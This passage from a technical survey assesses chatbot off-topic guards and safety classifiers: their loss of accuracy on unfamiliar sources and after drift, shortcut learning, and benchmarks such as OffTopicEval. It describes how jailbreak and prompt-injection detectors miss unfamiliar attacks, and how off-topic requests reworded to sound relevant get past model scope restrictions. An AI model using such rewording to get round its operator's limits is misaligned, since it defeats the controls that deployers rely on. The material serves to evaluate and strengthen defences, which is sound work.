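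A third arrangement uses the fast filter to classify messages that are clearly on-topic or clearly off-topic, and passes on only the uncertain ones. Chua and colleagues suggest this for their guards, with a fast embedding check first and the cross-encoder for uncertain messages. This arrangement saves the most computation, but nothing corrects the mistakes the fast filter makes with high confidence.

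Uber tried a version of this in which an embedding search handled messages very similar to stored examples and a language model judged the rest. Pal and colleagues rated its accuracy as high, but it required maintaining a collection of examples for every agent as well as a language model. They chose instead to run the language model on every message. The model activates only about three billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time and took a median of 95 milliseconds per message in their comparison, so screening messages first would have saved little time or computation.

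## Loss of accuracy on text from unfamiliar sources

A guard's test score predicts its performance after launch only if the messages it then receives resemble those in the test. Ordinary users unintentionally send messages that don't. They ask the healthcare assistant about a payment the government announced last week, paste in a four-page hospital letter, copy a table from a spreadsheet, or switch between English and Malay mid-sentence. All of these messages can be on-topic, but the guard may not have trained on anything like them.

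A classifier's test error is an average over kinds of message, weighted by how common each kind is in the test set. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of ordinary questions and 30% of pasted letters. If letters make up 1% of the test set, the measured error is 2.3%. The same classifier will have an error of 7.6% on real traffic if letters make up 20% of it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives later. If only the share of off-topic messages changes, the developer can correct the scores with the base-rate formula. New wording, lengths or subjects are harder to deal with because the training data contains few examples of them. If the chatbot's scope changes, some of the old labels become wrong and someone has to relabel those messages.

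### A bound on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do on text from a new source. Let S be the source of the training text and T the target, which for a guard is what users write. Leaving out the uncertainty from finite samples, a classifier h satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

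Here ε_T(h) is the error on users' messages and ε_S(h) is the error on new text from the training source. An ordinary test measures only one term on the right-hand side, ε_S(h).

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much training text and users' messages differ for classifiers of the same type as h. Two classifiers with flat boundaries might disagree on 1% of the training text but 11% of users' messages, because many of those messages fall between the two boundaries. The training text then gives little indication of which boundary is better. Half of d is the largest difference between these two disagreement rates over all pairs of classifiers, so in this example half of d is at least 10 percentage points.

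The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors on S and T that any single classifier of this type can reach. It is large if the two kinds of text need different boundaries, for example because the annotators counted sick pay as healthcare policy and the operator doesn't.

Suppose the guard has an error of 2% on an ordinary test, half the measured divergence between the test text and users' messages (½d) is 10%, and the lowest combined error that any classifier of its type could achieve on both (λ) is 3%. The guard's error on users' messages is then at most 15%, the sum of the three.

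To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error. On users' messages, h can be wrong only where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on users' messages at most ½d more often than on training text, and on training text they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

A developer can roughly estimate d without any labels by training a classifier to distinguish users' messages from training messages. If it can't do better than guessing, d is probably small. But estimating λ requires labelled messages from users, so unlabelled traffic alone can't show that a guard still works. The bound can also be very loose. For example, the name of a new payment method may make recent messages easy to recognise, which raises d, even though the guard doesn't use the name and classifies the messages correctly.

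### Learning where a text came from

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to what the user is asking, which is called a shortcut. Suppose all the on-topic examples for the healthcare assistant come from a list of frequently asked questions, and all the off-topic ones come from a collection of instructions such as "Write a poem about autumn". A guard could label every example correctly by separating questions from commands. It would get a perfect score on held-out examples from the same two sources, but it would block an on-topic request such as "Write me a summary of the dental subsidy rules".

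*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of shortcut in safety classifiers. The researchers trained support vector machines on the internal activations of language models, using a dataset of harmful requests and a dataset of harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar datasets of harmful requests. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data, which suggests that a classifier can score well on that data without detecting harmful meaning.

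Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest of the sentence the same, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The classifiers had therefore mostly learned the form of the sentence. They also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

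Each class came from only one dataset, so these classifiers could have learned to recognize the source of a text instead of the kind of request. Adding more sources per class should make that harder.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether training on a wide mixture of sources is enough to keep a classifier accurate on unfamiliar ones. The study combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or other data that an AI agent reads. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

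Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the classifier has always seen other prompts from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats the process until each dataset has had its turn. (Two very similar datasets counted as one here, which made 17 rounds.)

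The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. This means it ranked a harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious than a malicious one in about 1 of 250 pairs in the ordinary test and about 1 of 11 on unseen datasets. Across four language models from three families, the gap in AUC between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets came with official test sets, which show how much the loss varies:

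| Dataset | Accuracy, other prompts from it in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless work emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, which could explain the small gaps but probably doesn't explain the large ones. The Enron row matters most for false alarms. The false-positive rate on these emails, which were not written to fool a classifier, was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't.

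Fomin also could not have predicted the weak spots from another model's results. On one dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama-based classifier caught 98.9% without having been trained on the dataset, while one based on a small Qwen model caught none.

Some of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts and so have no AUC of their own, so the calculation pools scores from all 17 classifiers. If one classifier generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

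### How much of the classifier was shortcuts

When a dataset contains only one class, a classifier can infer the label from any feature that identifies the dataset. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the loss of accuracy, however, because accuracy on five mixed datasets was still an average of 12.5 points lower in leave-one-out testing than in ordinary testing.

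Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, which people can often interpret. For each feature, let w be its weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ its weight when dataset i is left out. Its retention is

r = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

A feature's r is near 1 if the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and near 0 if its weight comes from a single dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if r was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with Llama and 22 (44%) with Google's Gemma 3. The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the share from 14% to 56%.

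Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing. A developer who checked only whether the features seemed sensible could easily have trusted it.

Seven attempts to close the gap failed, changing the overall result on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and adversarial training, which penalises the classifier if a second network can identify a prompt's dataset from the classifier's internal representation. The worst of the seven deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one unseen dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, so some of the information that identifies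 a source also helps the classifier recognise attacks.

Deleting the 14 shortcut features lowered AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. They are better understood as a result of training data in which source and label are correlated.

### What carries over to topics

Fomin's study and the study by Wang and colleagues tested classifiers for malicious prompts, and neither included an off-topic guard. Random splits should usually overstate the accuracy of off-topic guards too, because they put messages similar to the training messages in the test set regardless of what the labels mean. The Singapore off-topic guards, for example, missed more off-topic messages when a different language model wrote the test messages.

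An off-topic classifier should probably lose less accuracy than an attack detector when plainly unrelated requests arrive in an unfamiliar style. Leaving out a dataset of attacks often removes a whole kind of attack from training, whereas two collections of questions about healthcare policy still share a subject. Words are also better evidence of topic than of harm. For example, "subsidy" suggests healthcare policy, but "kill" is weak evidence that a request is dangerous. Finally, embedding models have already learned to group texts by subject.

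This argument fails if the on-topic and off-topic examples come from different sources, as they often do. For example, the Japanese export-control guard used expert questions for one class and an existing test collection for the other. The best precaution is to get examples of both classes from every source. If the on-topic examples include support emails, the off-topic ones should include support emails too.

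A developer can also run a small leave-one-out test. Suppose the healthcare assistant has messages from staff, from an old enquiry form and from a language model. Training on two of these sources and testing on the third, with each source left out in turn, gives a better estimate of how the guard will handle a fourth source than any random split. The estimate is still rough, because three sources give only three results, however many messages each contains. If the guard takes the scope description as an input, the developer should also leave out whole scopes, because a new chatbot will have a scope that was not in the training data.

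### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar text

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows why a guard can't be relied on to be unsure about unfamiliar messages and pass them to a stronger model. The researchers trained several jailbreak detectors, including some simple enough to run on an ordinary processor, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

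| Detector | Recall, familiar sources | Recall, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) on word and character counts | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 2, two billion parameters, fine-tuned | 97.1% | 66.5% |

All four classifiers look equally good on familiar sources. On unfamiliar ones, the pretrained language models in the last two rows lost much less accuracy, presumably because their pretraining included words that never appeared in the jailbreak data. A classifier based on word counts gives a new word no weight, so its score depends on the common words that remain. If those lean towards "harmless", the score can be low enough to make the classifier look certain.

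Majhi and colleagues put the decision trees in a pipeline that sent a prompt to a stronger model only if its score was between 0.35 and 0.65. They report that 72% of the unfamiliar attacks got confident "harmless" verdicts. That seems too high, because it counts all 2,307 attacks that the early stages would have let through, and the stronger model caught 397 of those. At most 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks, or 60%, can have been confident misses. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would not have revealed any of them.

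Widening the range of scores treated as uncertain helped somewhat, but the developer also needs to send the stronger model a random sample of the messages that the guard scored outside that range.

### Drift after launch

Users' messages also change gradually after launch, which is called drift. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect on a jailbreak detector using ten months of dated prompts from 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The harmless prompts came from real users, but the researchers simulated most of the jailbreak traffic from popularity votes on a website, so the speed of the drift is approximate.

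They then retrained the detector every week on all the data so far, either with correct labels for the new prompts or with labels that the detector itself had assigned the week before. These are the recalls at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Detector and first training data | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model trained, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
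| Whole model trained, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Only a final layer trained, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

A detector that started out accurate could stay up to date by retraining on its own labels, without any new human labels. This worked because new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones that it labelled nearly all of them correctly. When the detector started out less accurate, its mistakes entered the training data and left it worse than if it had not been retrained. The detector in the last row, a small classifier trained on a frozen embedding model, improved the most with correct labels but got worse when trained on its own. Many off-topic guards use the same design and may have the same problem.

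Self-labelling also can't adapt a guard to a sudden change. Piet and colleagues' detector caught only about one in ten of the attacks generated by two automated methods that were absent from its training data, so it would have labelled most of them wrongly. If the healthcare assistant's guard blocks questions about a new subsidy, it will label them off-topic, and training on those labels will make it more confident in blocking them.

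An off-topic guard may lose accuracy more slowly than a guard against attacks, because ordinary users, unlike attackers, have no reason to change their wording. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) offers some evidence from ordinary queries. It fine-tunes a model to check whether a stored answer fits a new question, then tracks the model's performance on later traffic. The benefit of fine-tuning levelled off but did not disappear. Between that point and the most distant traffic, the benefit shrank by about a fifth on questions from Quora and a third on search queries, and grew slightly on chatbot conversations.

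### How many new labels a repair takes

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, counted the labels needed to repair a safety classifier after drift. Their system adds a small classifier that estimates whether each of the main classifier's verdicts is wrong and reverses the ones that probably are. They simulated drift 100 times by mixing a new category of harm into recorded traffic. After each alarm, they retrained the small classifier on 300 newly labelled examples and checked it on 300 others, adding up to three more batches of 300 if it failed. It passed if recall and the false-positive rate were each no more than 5 points worse than before the drift.

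The repair passed in 79 of the 100 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median repair used 600 labels, half of them for checking the repair. Eight more cases passed when every available label was used, up to 3,720, and the other 13 never passed.

The figure of 600 is uncertain. Many of the old classifiers were already close to the standard, since recall improved in only 44 of the 79 repaired cases and the median change over all 79 was 1.4 points. The check used 300 examples, so chance alone typically moved the measured recall by 3 to 7 points, which is as large as the tolerance.

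In one of the 13 failures, thousands of labels for the small add-on made no difference, but fine-tuning the main classifier on 480 of them and then refitting the add-on met the standard. The original classifier's activations evidently lacked the information the add-on needed. A guard built on a frozen embedding model could have the same problem, so a developer who sees no improvement after several hundred new labels should try changing the embedding model before buying more.

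In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) updated a classifier for toxic comments with 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because the old classifier was likely to get them wrong. On later comments from the same source, recall rose modestly, from 0.845 to 0.878, and the published figures imply that the false-positive rate stayed at about 21%.

On a different and much harder dataset, recall rose from 0.711 to 0.852, but the false-positive rate, again calculated from the published figures, also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Much of the gain in recall may have come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues set the updated classifier's threshold on recent data to reach a recall of 0.85, while the old classifier kept a threshold set on its original data. The update also used more than 800 labels, because the researchers chose the 800 from a pool of 1,500 labelled examples and used another 1,500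 to set the threshold.

Both studies tested safety classifiers. For repairing an off-topic guard with one scope, several hundred recent messages are a reasonable starting point, with about half kept for testing. Resetting the threshold on those messages is worth trying before retraining because it takes almost no computation.

Deciding when to spend the budget is difficult without labels. Xin and colleagues' alarm for general changes in the text did not go off in either of their tests, although the classifier was missing more toxic comments in both. Sandoval and Topcu's alarm, which responds to signs of wrong verdicts, went off in all 100 of their detection runs, typically when the new category had reached about 11% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs without drift. Either kind of alarm could easily miss a new subject that makes up 1% of the healthcare assistant's messages, so the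 developer should also label a small random sample every month.

Retraining can also make a classifier worse. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), a paper on sorting documents, warns that an automatic update can make an important class worse while overall accuracy improves. Suppose 2% of the healthcare assistant's messages are off-topic, and an update cuts the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% but lowers recall from 90% to 60%. The overall error falls from 2.2% to 1.8%, but the guard misses four times as many off-topic messages. The paper recommends a fixed test that every new version must pass before it replaces the old one. For a guard, that test should set separate limits for misses and false alarms. It should also include a fresh sample of users' messages each time, because a test set that never changes will become out of date.

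## Off-topic requests worded like on-topic ones

An off-topic guard can miss an off-topic request because the rest of the message uses on-topic vocabulary. Some people write this way deliberately to get free use of a language model, but others do it by accident. For example, a user of the healthcare assistant might ask for help with a car loan in a message that is mostly about how hospital bills used up their savings.

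### How on-topic words move an embedding

An embedding covers the whole message at once, so the request and the words around it both affect its position. As a simplified model, suppose on-topic text points in one direction and a particular unrelated subject points in another, at right angles to it. If on-topic text has a share a of the message's weight, the message's cosine similarity to the on-topic direction is

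similarity = a / √(a² + (1 − a)²)

This is 0 for a wholly unrelated message, 1 for a wholly on-topic one and 0.71 for an even mixture.

If every training example is clear-cut, all the similarities are close to 0 or 1. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 then classify the training set equally well, but they treat mixed messages very differently:

| Cutoff | On-topic share needed to get through |
|---|---|
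| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 57% |

An SVM trained on off-topic examples from many unrelated subjects would put its boundary near the middle cutoff. It would accept a message once a little over a third of the message's weight was on-topic.

A higher cutoff blocks more of these messages, but it also blocks on-topic questions that come with a lot of other text. With a cutoff of 0.8, someone who describes a holiday at length before asking whether a subsidy covers an injury abroad may get the stock refusal. In this model, no cutoff can separate that message from the one about the car loan if both have the same mixture of subjects. Real embeddings, unlike simple averages, keep some information about which part is the request, but a guard has to learn to use it, and it can classify clear-cut training examples correctly without doing so.

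### Export-control terms in unrelated questions

Rzepka and colleagues measured this effect on their Japanese export-control guards, which had learned from 86 clear-cut examples of each class. They added between one and five randomly chosen export-control terms to off-topic questions and counted how many the guards still blocked. These are the results on the larger of their two test collections, which has 336 questions:

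| Embedding model | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual Gemma 2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Multilingual E5 | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| BGE-M3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| Japanese BERT | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid method, which compares each message with the average on-topic embedding, resists added terms much better than the SVM, but this holds only for Gemma 2, the strongest of the five embedding models. With the other four, the SVM blocked more questions than the centroid method in 38 of 40 comparisons across the two test collections. Adding five terms left the centroid method with E5 blocking only 9% of off-topic questions, so a developer who chose the method for its robustness could end up with a guard that misses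 most of them.

They explain the Gemma 2 result by describing the centroid guard as a "purity filter". The 86 expert questions lie close together, and any added text, even export-control vocabulary, moves a message away from them. In the simplified model, this corresponds to a very high cutoff. If the explanation is right, the guard would probably also block a genuine question that came with a list of products.

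The experiment can't rule this out, because it didn't measure a false-positive rate. All 86 on-topic questions were used for training, so none were left for testing. A guard that blocked every message would have scored 100% on every test. Adding the same terms to on-topic questions the guard hadn't seen would show whether it recognises off-topic requests or just rejects anything unusual.

### Unsupported requests from the right subject

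Many users ask for things that are related to a chatbot's subject but that it wasn't built to handle. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) built a test for such requests from CLINC150. They treated ten of its 15 banking intents as supported and five similar ones, such as asking for an account balance, as off-topic. They trained classifiers on five examples of each supported intent, and the classifiers blocked a query when their confidence was low.

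RoBERTa blocked 97% of unrelated queries but only 78% of unsupported banking queries. Its accuracy on supported queries was 84% in both tests, so a stricter threshold in one test can't explain the gap. Training on all the available examples didn't fix the problem, because it also raised the model's confidence on the unsupported queries.

Shared keywords explain only part of this confusion. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most and masked the five most frequent words that each pair shared. The model still misclassified most of these pairs. In one example, its confidence was 0.84, although only a few ordinary words of the query remained.

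They also read 100 of CLINC150's own off-topic queries and found four related to banking and none related to credit cards. So for a single-subject chatbot, recall on CLINC150 mostly measures how well a guard blocks unrelated requests.

### Reworded questions for 21 assistants

The largest test of off-topic requests with on-topic wording is *OffTopicEval*, which covers 20 open-weight models. Lei and colleagues turned each model into 21 assistants, such as a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper, by giving it a system prompt that lists what it may and may not do. They then asked 3,351 off-topic exam questions, both in their original form and reworded by another language model to look relevant to the assistant. An automated check found that nearly 99% of the reworded questions kept their original meaning.

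These were language models instructed to refuse off-topic questions themselves, not trained classifiers. The results are therefore most relevant to chatbots without a separate guard and to guards that are prompted language models.

The paper's headline claim is that models failed to refuse 12.24% of plain questions and 70.72% of reworded ones on average. Its results tables don't support either figure as an average over the 20 models. Both figures match the three models named in the same passage (Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B), which failed to refuse 12.24% of plain questions and about 83% of reworded ones, a difference of 70.72 percentage points. In English, the 12 models in the main table failed to refuse about 30% of plain questions and 74% of reworded ones.

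The table below shows some of these models along with three commercial ones:

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
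| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Mistral gets a slightly higher combined score than Qwen-3 (80.0 against 77.8) because the score gives equal weight to accepting proper questions and refusing off-topic ones. Real traffic rarely contains equal numbers of the two. If 2% of 100,000 messages were off-topic and all of those had been reworded to sound on-topic, Mistral would catch about 950 more of them than Qwen-3 but turn away about 25,000 more proper questions.

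Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all of these reworded questions and still accepted most proper ones. Lei and colleagues tested no models from 2026, but newer flagship models would probably do at least as well on the same questions. Lei and colleagues also found a further rewording that got a coding question past Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-5, so a high score on this test doesn't rule out other weaknesses.

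Lei and colleagues argue that reasoning before answering makes models more vulnerable, but their results for reworded questions are mixed. Of the seven Qwen-3 models they tested in English both with and without reasoning, four refused fewer reworded questions with reasoning and three refused more. With reasoning, the refusal rate rose from 24% to 93% for the 30-billion-parameter model and fell from 17% to 4% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

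Accepting one off-topic question can also make a chatbot more likely to accept others. In a test with the human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it accepted a reworded one earlier in the conversation. Gemma-3 showed no drop on plain questions, but all five models tested this way refused fewer reworded questions after accepting one. A separate guard that receives only the current message would avoid this problem but might misread follow-up questions.

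### Other languages

Lei and colleagues translated their questions into Chinese and Hindi. The 12 models in the main table refused on average 26% of reworded questions in English, 34% in Chinese and 44% in Hindi. They also accepted fewer proper questions in Hindi, 81% compared with 88% in English, so they weren't necessarily better at recognising off-topic requests in Hindi. Mistral refused 97% of the reworded Hindi questions but accepted only 49% of the proper ones. Translating the questions after rewording them may also have weakened the effect of the new wording.

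Rzepka and colleagues tested their Japanese-trained guards on 34 off-topic English questions with no added terms. The SVM blocked at least 33 with every embedding model. The centroid guard blocked all 34 with three of the models, but only 28 with BGE-M3 and 27 with Sentence-BERT.

The researchers take the best results as evidence that, with multilingual embeddings, a boundary between on-topic and off-topic questions learned in one language also works in another. But Japanese BERT, which was trained only on Japanese text, also scored 100% with both methods. It may place all English text far from the Japanese on-topic questions, in which case the guard would also block English questions about export controls. The study couldn't test this because it had no on-topic questions in English. A developer whose users write in several languages needs both on-topic and off-topic test messages in each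 language.

### Adding near misses to the training set

The most direct remedy is to train on off-topic messages that resemble on-topic ones. Li (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, used a language model to write such messages cheaply. Intent classifiers had more trouble detecting these messages than ordinary off-topic queries, and adding them to the training data improved detection of both kinds.

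In the simplified model, a near miss with a similarity of 0.7 and an off-topic label rules out every cutoff below 0.7. If the training set has no on-topic messages with similar mixtures, the guard can fit the new example by becoming stricter with all messages, which raises the false-positive rate. The developer should therefore add mixed messages of both kinds, such as a car-loan request that mentions healthcare as background and a healthcare question that mentions a car loan as background. With enough such pairs, the guard can no longer predict the label from vocabulary alone.

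Training on pairs of similarly worded on-topic and off-topic requests works only if the embedding captures the difference between them. If it doesn't, more pairs won't help a guard built on frozen embeddings, and the developer needs a cross-encoder or another model that reads the whole message in context. Rzepka and colleagues suggest training their SVM on questions with added terms but haven't yet tested this.

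### Judging the request apart from its wording

Another approach is to identify what the user wants before judging whether it is on-topic. Lei and colleagues tried two short instructions placed after the user's message. The first is to restate the question in its simplest form before responding, and the second is to return to the system prompt, which contains the scope. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of proper English questions accepted and the second is the percentage of reworded ones refused.

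| Model | No instruction | Restate the question | Return to the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 / 4.2 | 91.4 / 37.1 | 98.3 / 85.4 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 84.6 / 24.0 | 88.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 96.8 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1 / 27.8 | 90.8 / 75.1 | 84.4 / 80.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 / 76.4 | 76.3 / 89.4 | 79.7 / 99.3 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 / 18.2 | 92.7 / 19.5 | 37.1 / 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 / 63.4 | 98.4 / 74.5 | 98.2 / 73.4 |
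| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 / 37.3 | 81.9 / 70.6 | 56.6 / 93.8 |

For Llama-3.3, the instruction to return to the scope solved most of the problem and caused almost no extra refusals of proper questions. The same instruction made Gemma-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse a large share of proper questions. The effect also depends on the language. In English, the instruction improved Mistral's results on both off-topic and proper questions, but its acceptance of proper questions fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. The instructions require no training, but a developer should test them on proper questions in every language the chatbot supports.

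A more exact description of the assistant's scope also helps. In Pal and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, Uber's guard model caught 57.3% of off-topic messages when given only a general description of each assistant. Some of these messages would be on-topic for a different assistant, so they are fluent and sound like real tasks. Giving the model a list of permitted requests raised the share caught to 83.3%, and revising the list once raised it to 93.5%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 3.6–3.7%. Pal and colleagues revised the list after studying the guard's errors on this benchmark, so some of the last gain may not carry over to new messages, although they also checked it on held-out data.

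Used alone, a list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of off-topic messages. Such a list can describe known attacks, but not every reasonable request that a different assistant should handle.

Pal and colleagues also tested 180 messages that join a proper request to an improper one, and the guard blocked 92.2% of them. If the developer wants the chatbot to answer the proper part, most of these blocks are false alarms, and the false-positive rate on the benchmark rises from 3.6% to 17.1%. A guard that returns one verdict for the whole message can't block only the improper part, so the developer would have to split the message into separate requests first.

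Judging a request apart from its wording can also lead a classifier to reject on-topic messages. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts CLINC150 queries using written descriptions of categories. It caught 891 of the 1,000 off-topic queries and wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 on-topic ones, slightly better on both counts than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the test described earlier. Some of the wrong rejections came from reading indirect requests literally. For example, the classifier took "sorry i missed that" as an apology when the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself.

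### Formal guarantees

Tests can show only that a guard handles the wordings someone has tried. Formal verification aims to prove that a classifier gives the right verdict for every input in a region. The value of such a proof depends on which region it covers.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied it to three safety classifiers for toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. They passed 10,000 known harmful texts through each classifier and recorded the list of numbers that reaches its final layer. They then drew a box around these points, with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ for each number. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight wᵢ and adds a constant b, so the lowest score anywhere in the box, before conversion to a probability, is

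z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the lowest score in the box is high enough to count as harmful, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, if the first number is between 0.5 and 1, the second is between 0 and 0.4, their weights are 2 and −1, and b = 0, the lowest score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. That is a probability of about 0.65, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 passes.

Every box failed for all three classifiers, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. This is limited evidence of hidden flaws, because some of the 10,000 harmful texts already scored below 0.07, far under the thresholds, and any box containing such a text is bound to fail. The method also can't turn a failing point back into text, so some failing points may not correspond to any message a person could write.

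Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, it would flag 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts in the test set.

This does not guarantee anything about wording, because the proof covers only the final layer, and only points near those of known harmful texts. For an off-topic guard, the equivalent region would surround known off-topic messages, but the guard misses off-topic requests worded like on-topic ones because their embeddings lie near those of on-topic messages.

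Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid the problem by checking the chatbot's answer instead of the user's message. Their method, VALID, uses a small second model, the guide, that has learned only from on-topic text. The main model L writes an answer y to the prompt x, and the guide G calculates how probable y would be as on-topic text, without seeing x. The system accepts the answer only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where N is the answer's length in tokens and k sets how strict the check is. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. The probability that the whole system gives answer y is therefore at most

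2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The bound holds because the system never returns an answer that fails the check, and an answer that passes has a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each of at most T attempts. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so it applies to every possible wording.

Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰. The bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If the guide gives each token of an on-topic answer of the same length a probability of 2⁻⁴, the bound is 2²⁰. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound doesn't restrict the answer.

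In a test on medical questions, Emde and colleagues could keep the bound below one in 100,000 for every off-topic answer in their test set while rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. The system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of one in ten billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

The bound applies to one exact answer at a time. A chatbot can phrase an off-topic answer in a huge number of ways, and if a million of them each have a bound of one in 100,000, the bounds add up to 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. VALID therefore doesn't prove that off-topic answers are rare overall. The guide also can't catch a short answer such as "once a year", which could answer both a medical question and one about car maintenance.

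Training data limits this method too. The guide in the medical test was trained on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, far more on-topic text than most developers have when they launch a chatbot. It would probably assign a low probability to a correct answer about a subsidy announced last week, and the system might reject that answer until someone retrained the guide. The check also runs after the main model has written its answer, so it doesn't save the computation that many off-topic guards are meant to save.

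## How much test data it takes to know the error rates

A guard can be good even when its developer has too little test data to know it. Suppose the healthcare assistant's guard misses 1% of off-topic messages and the developer tests it on 50 of them. It has about a 60% chance of catching all 50. A guard that misses 3% would still have about a 20% chance of doing so, so the test does little to distinguish the two guards.

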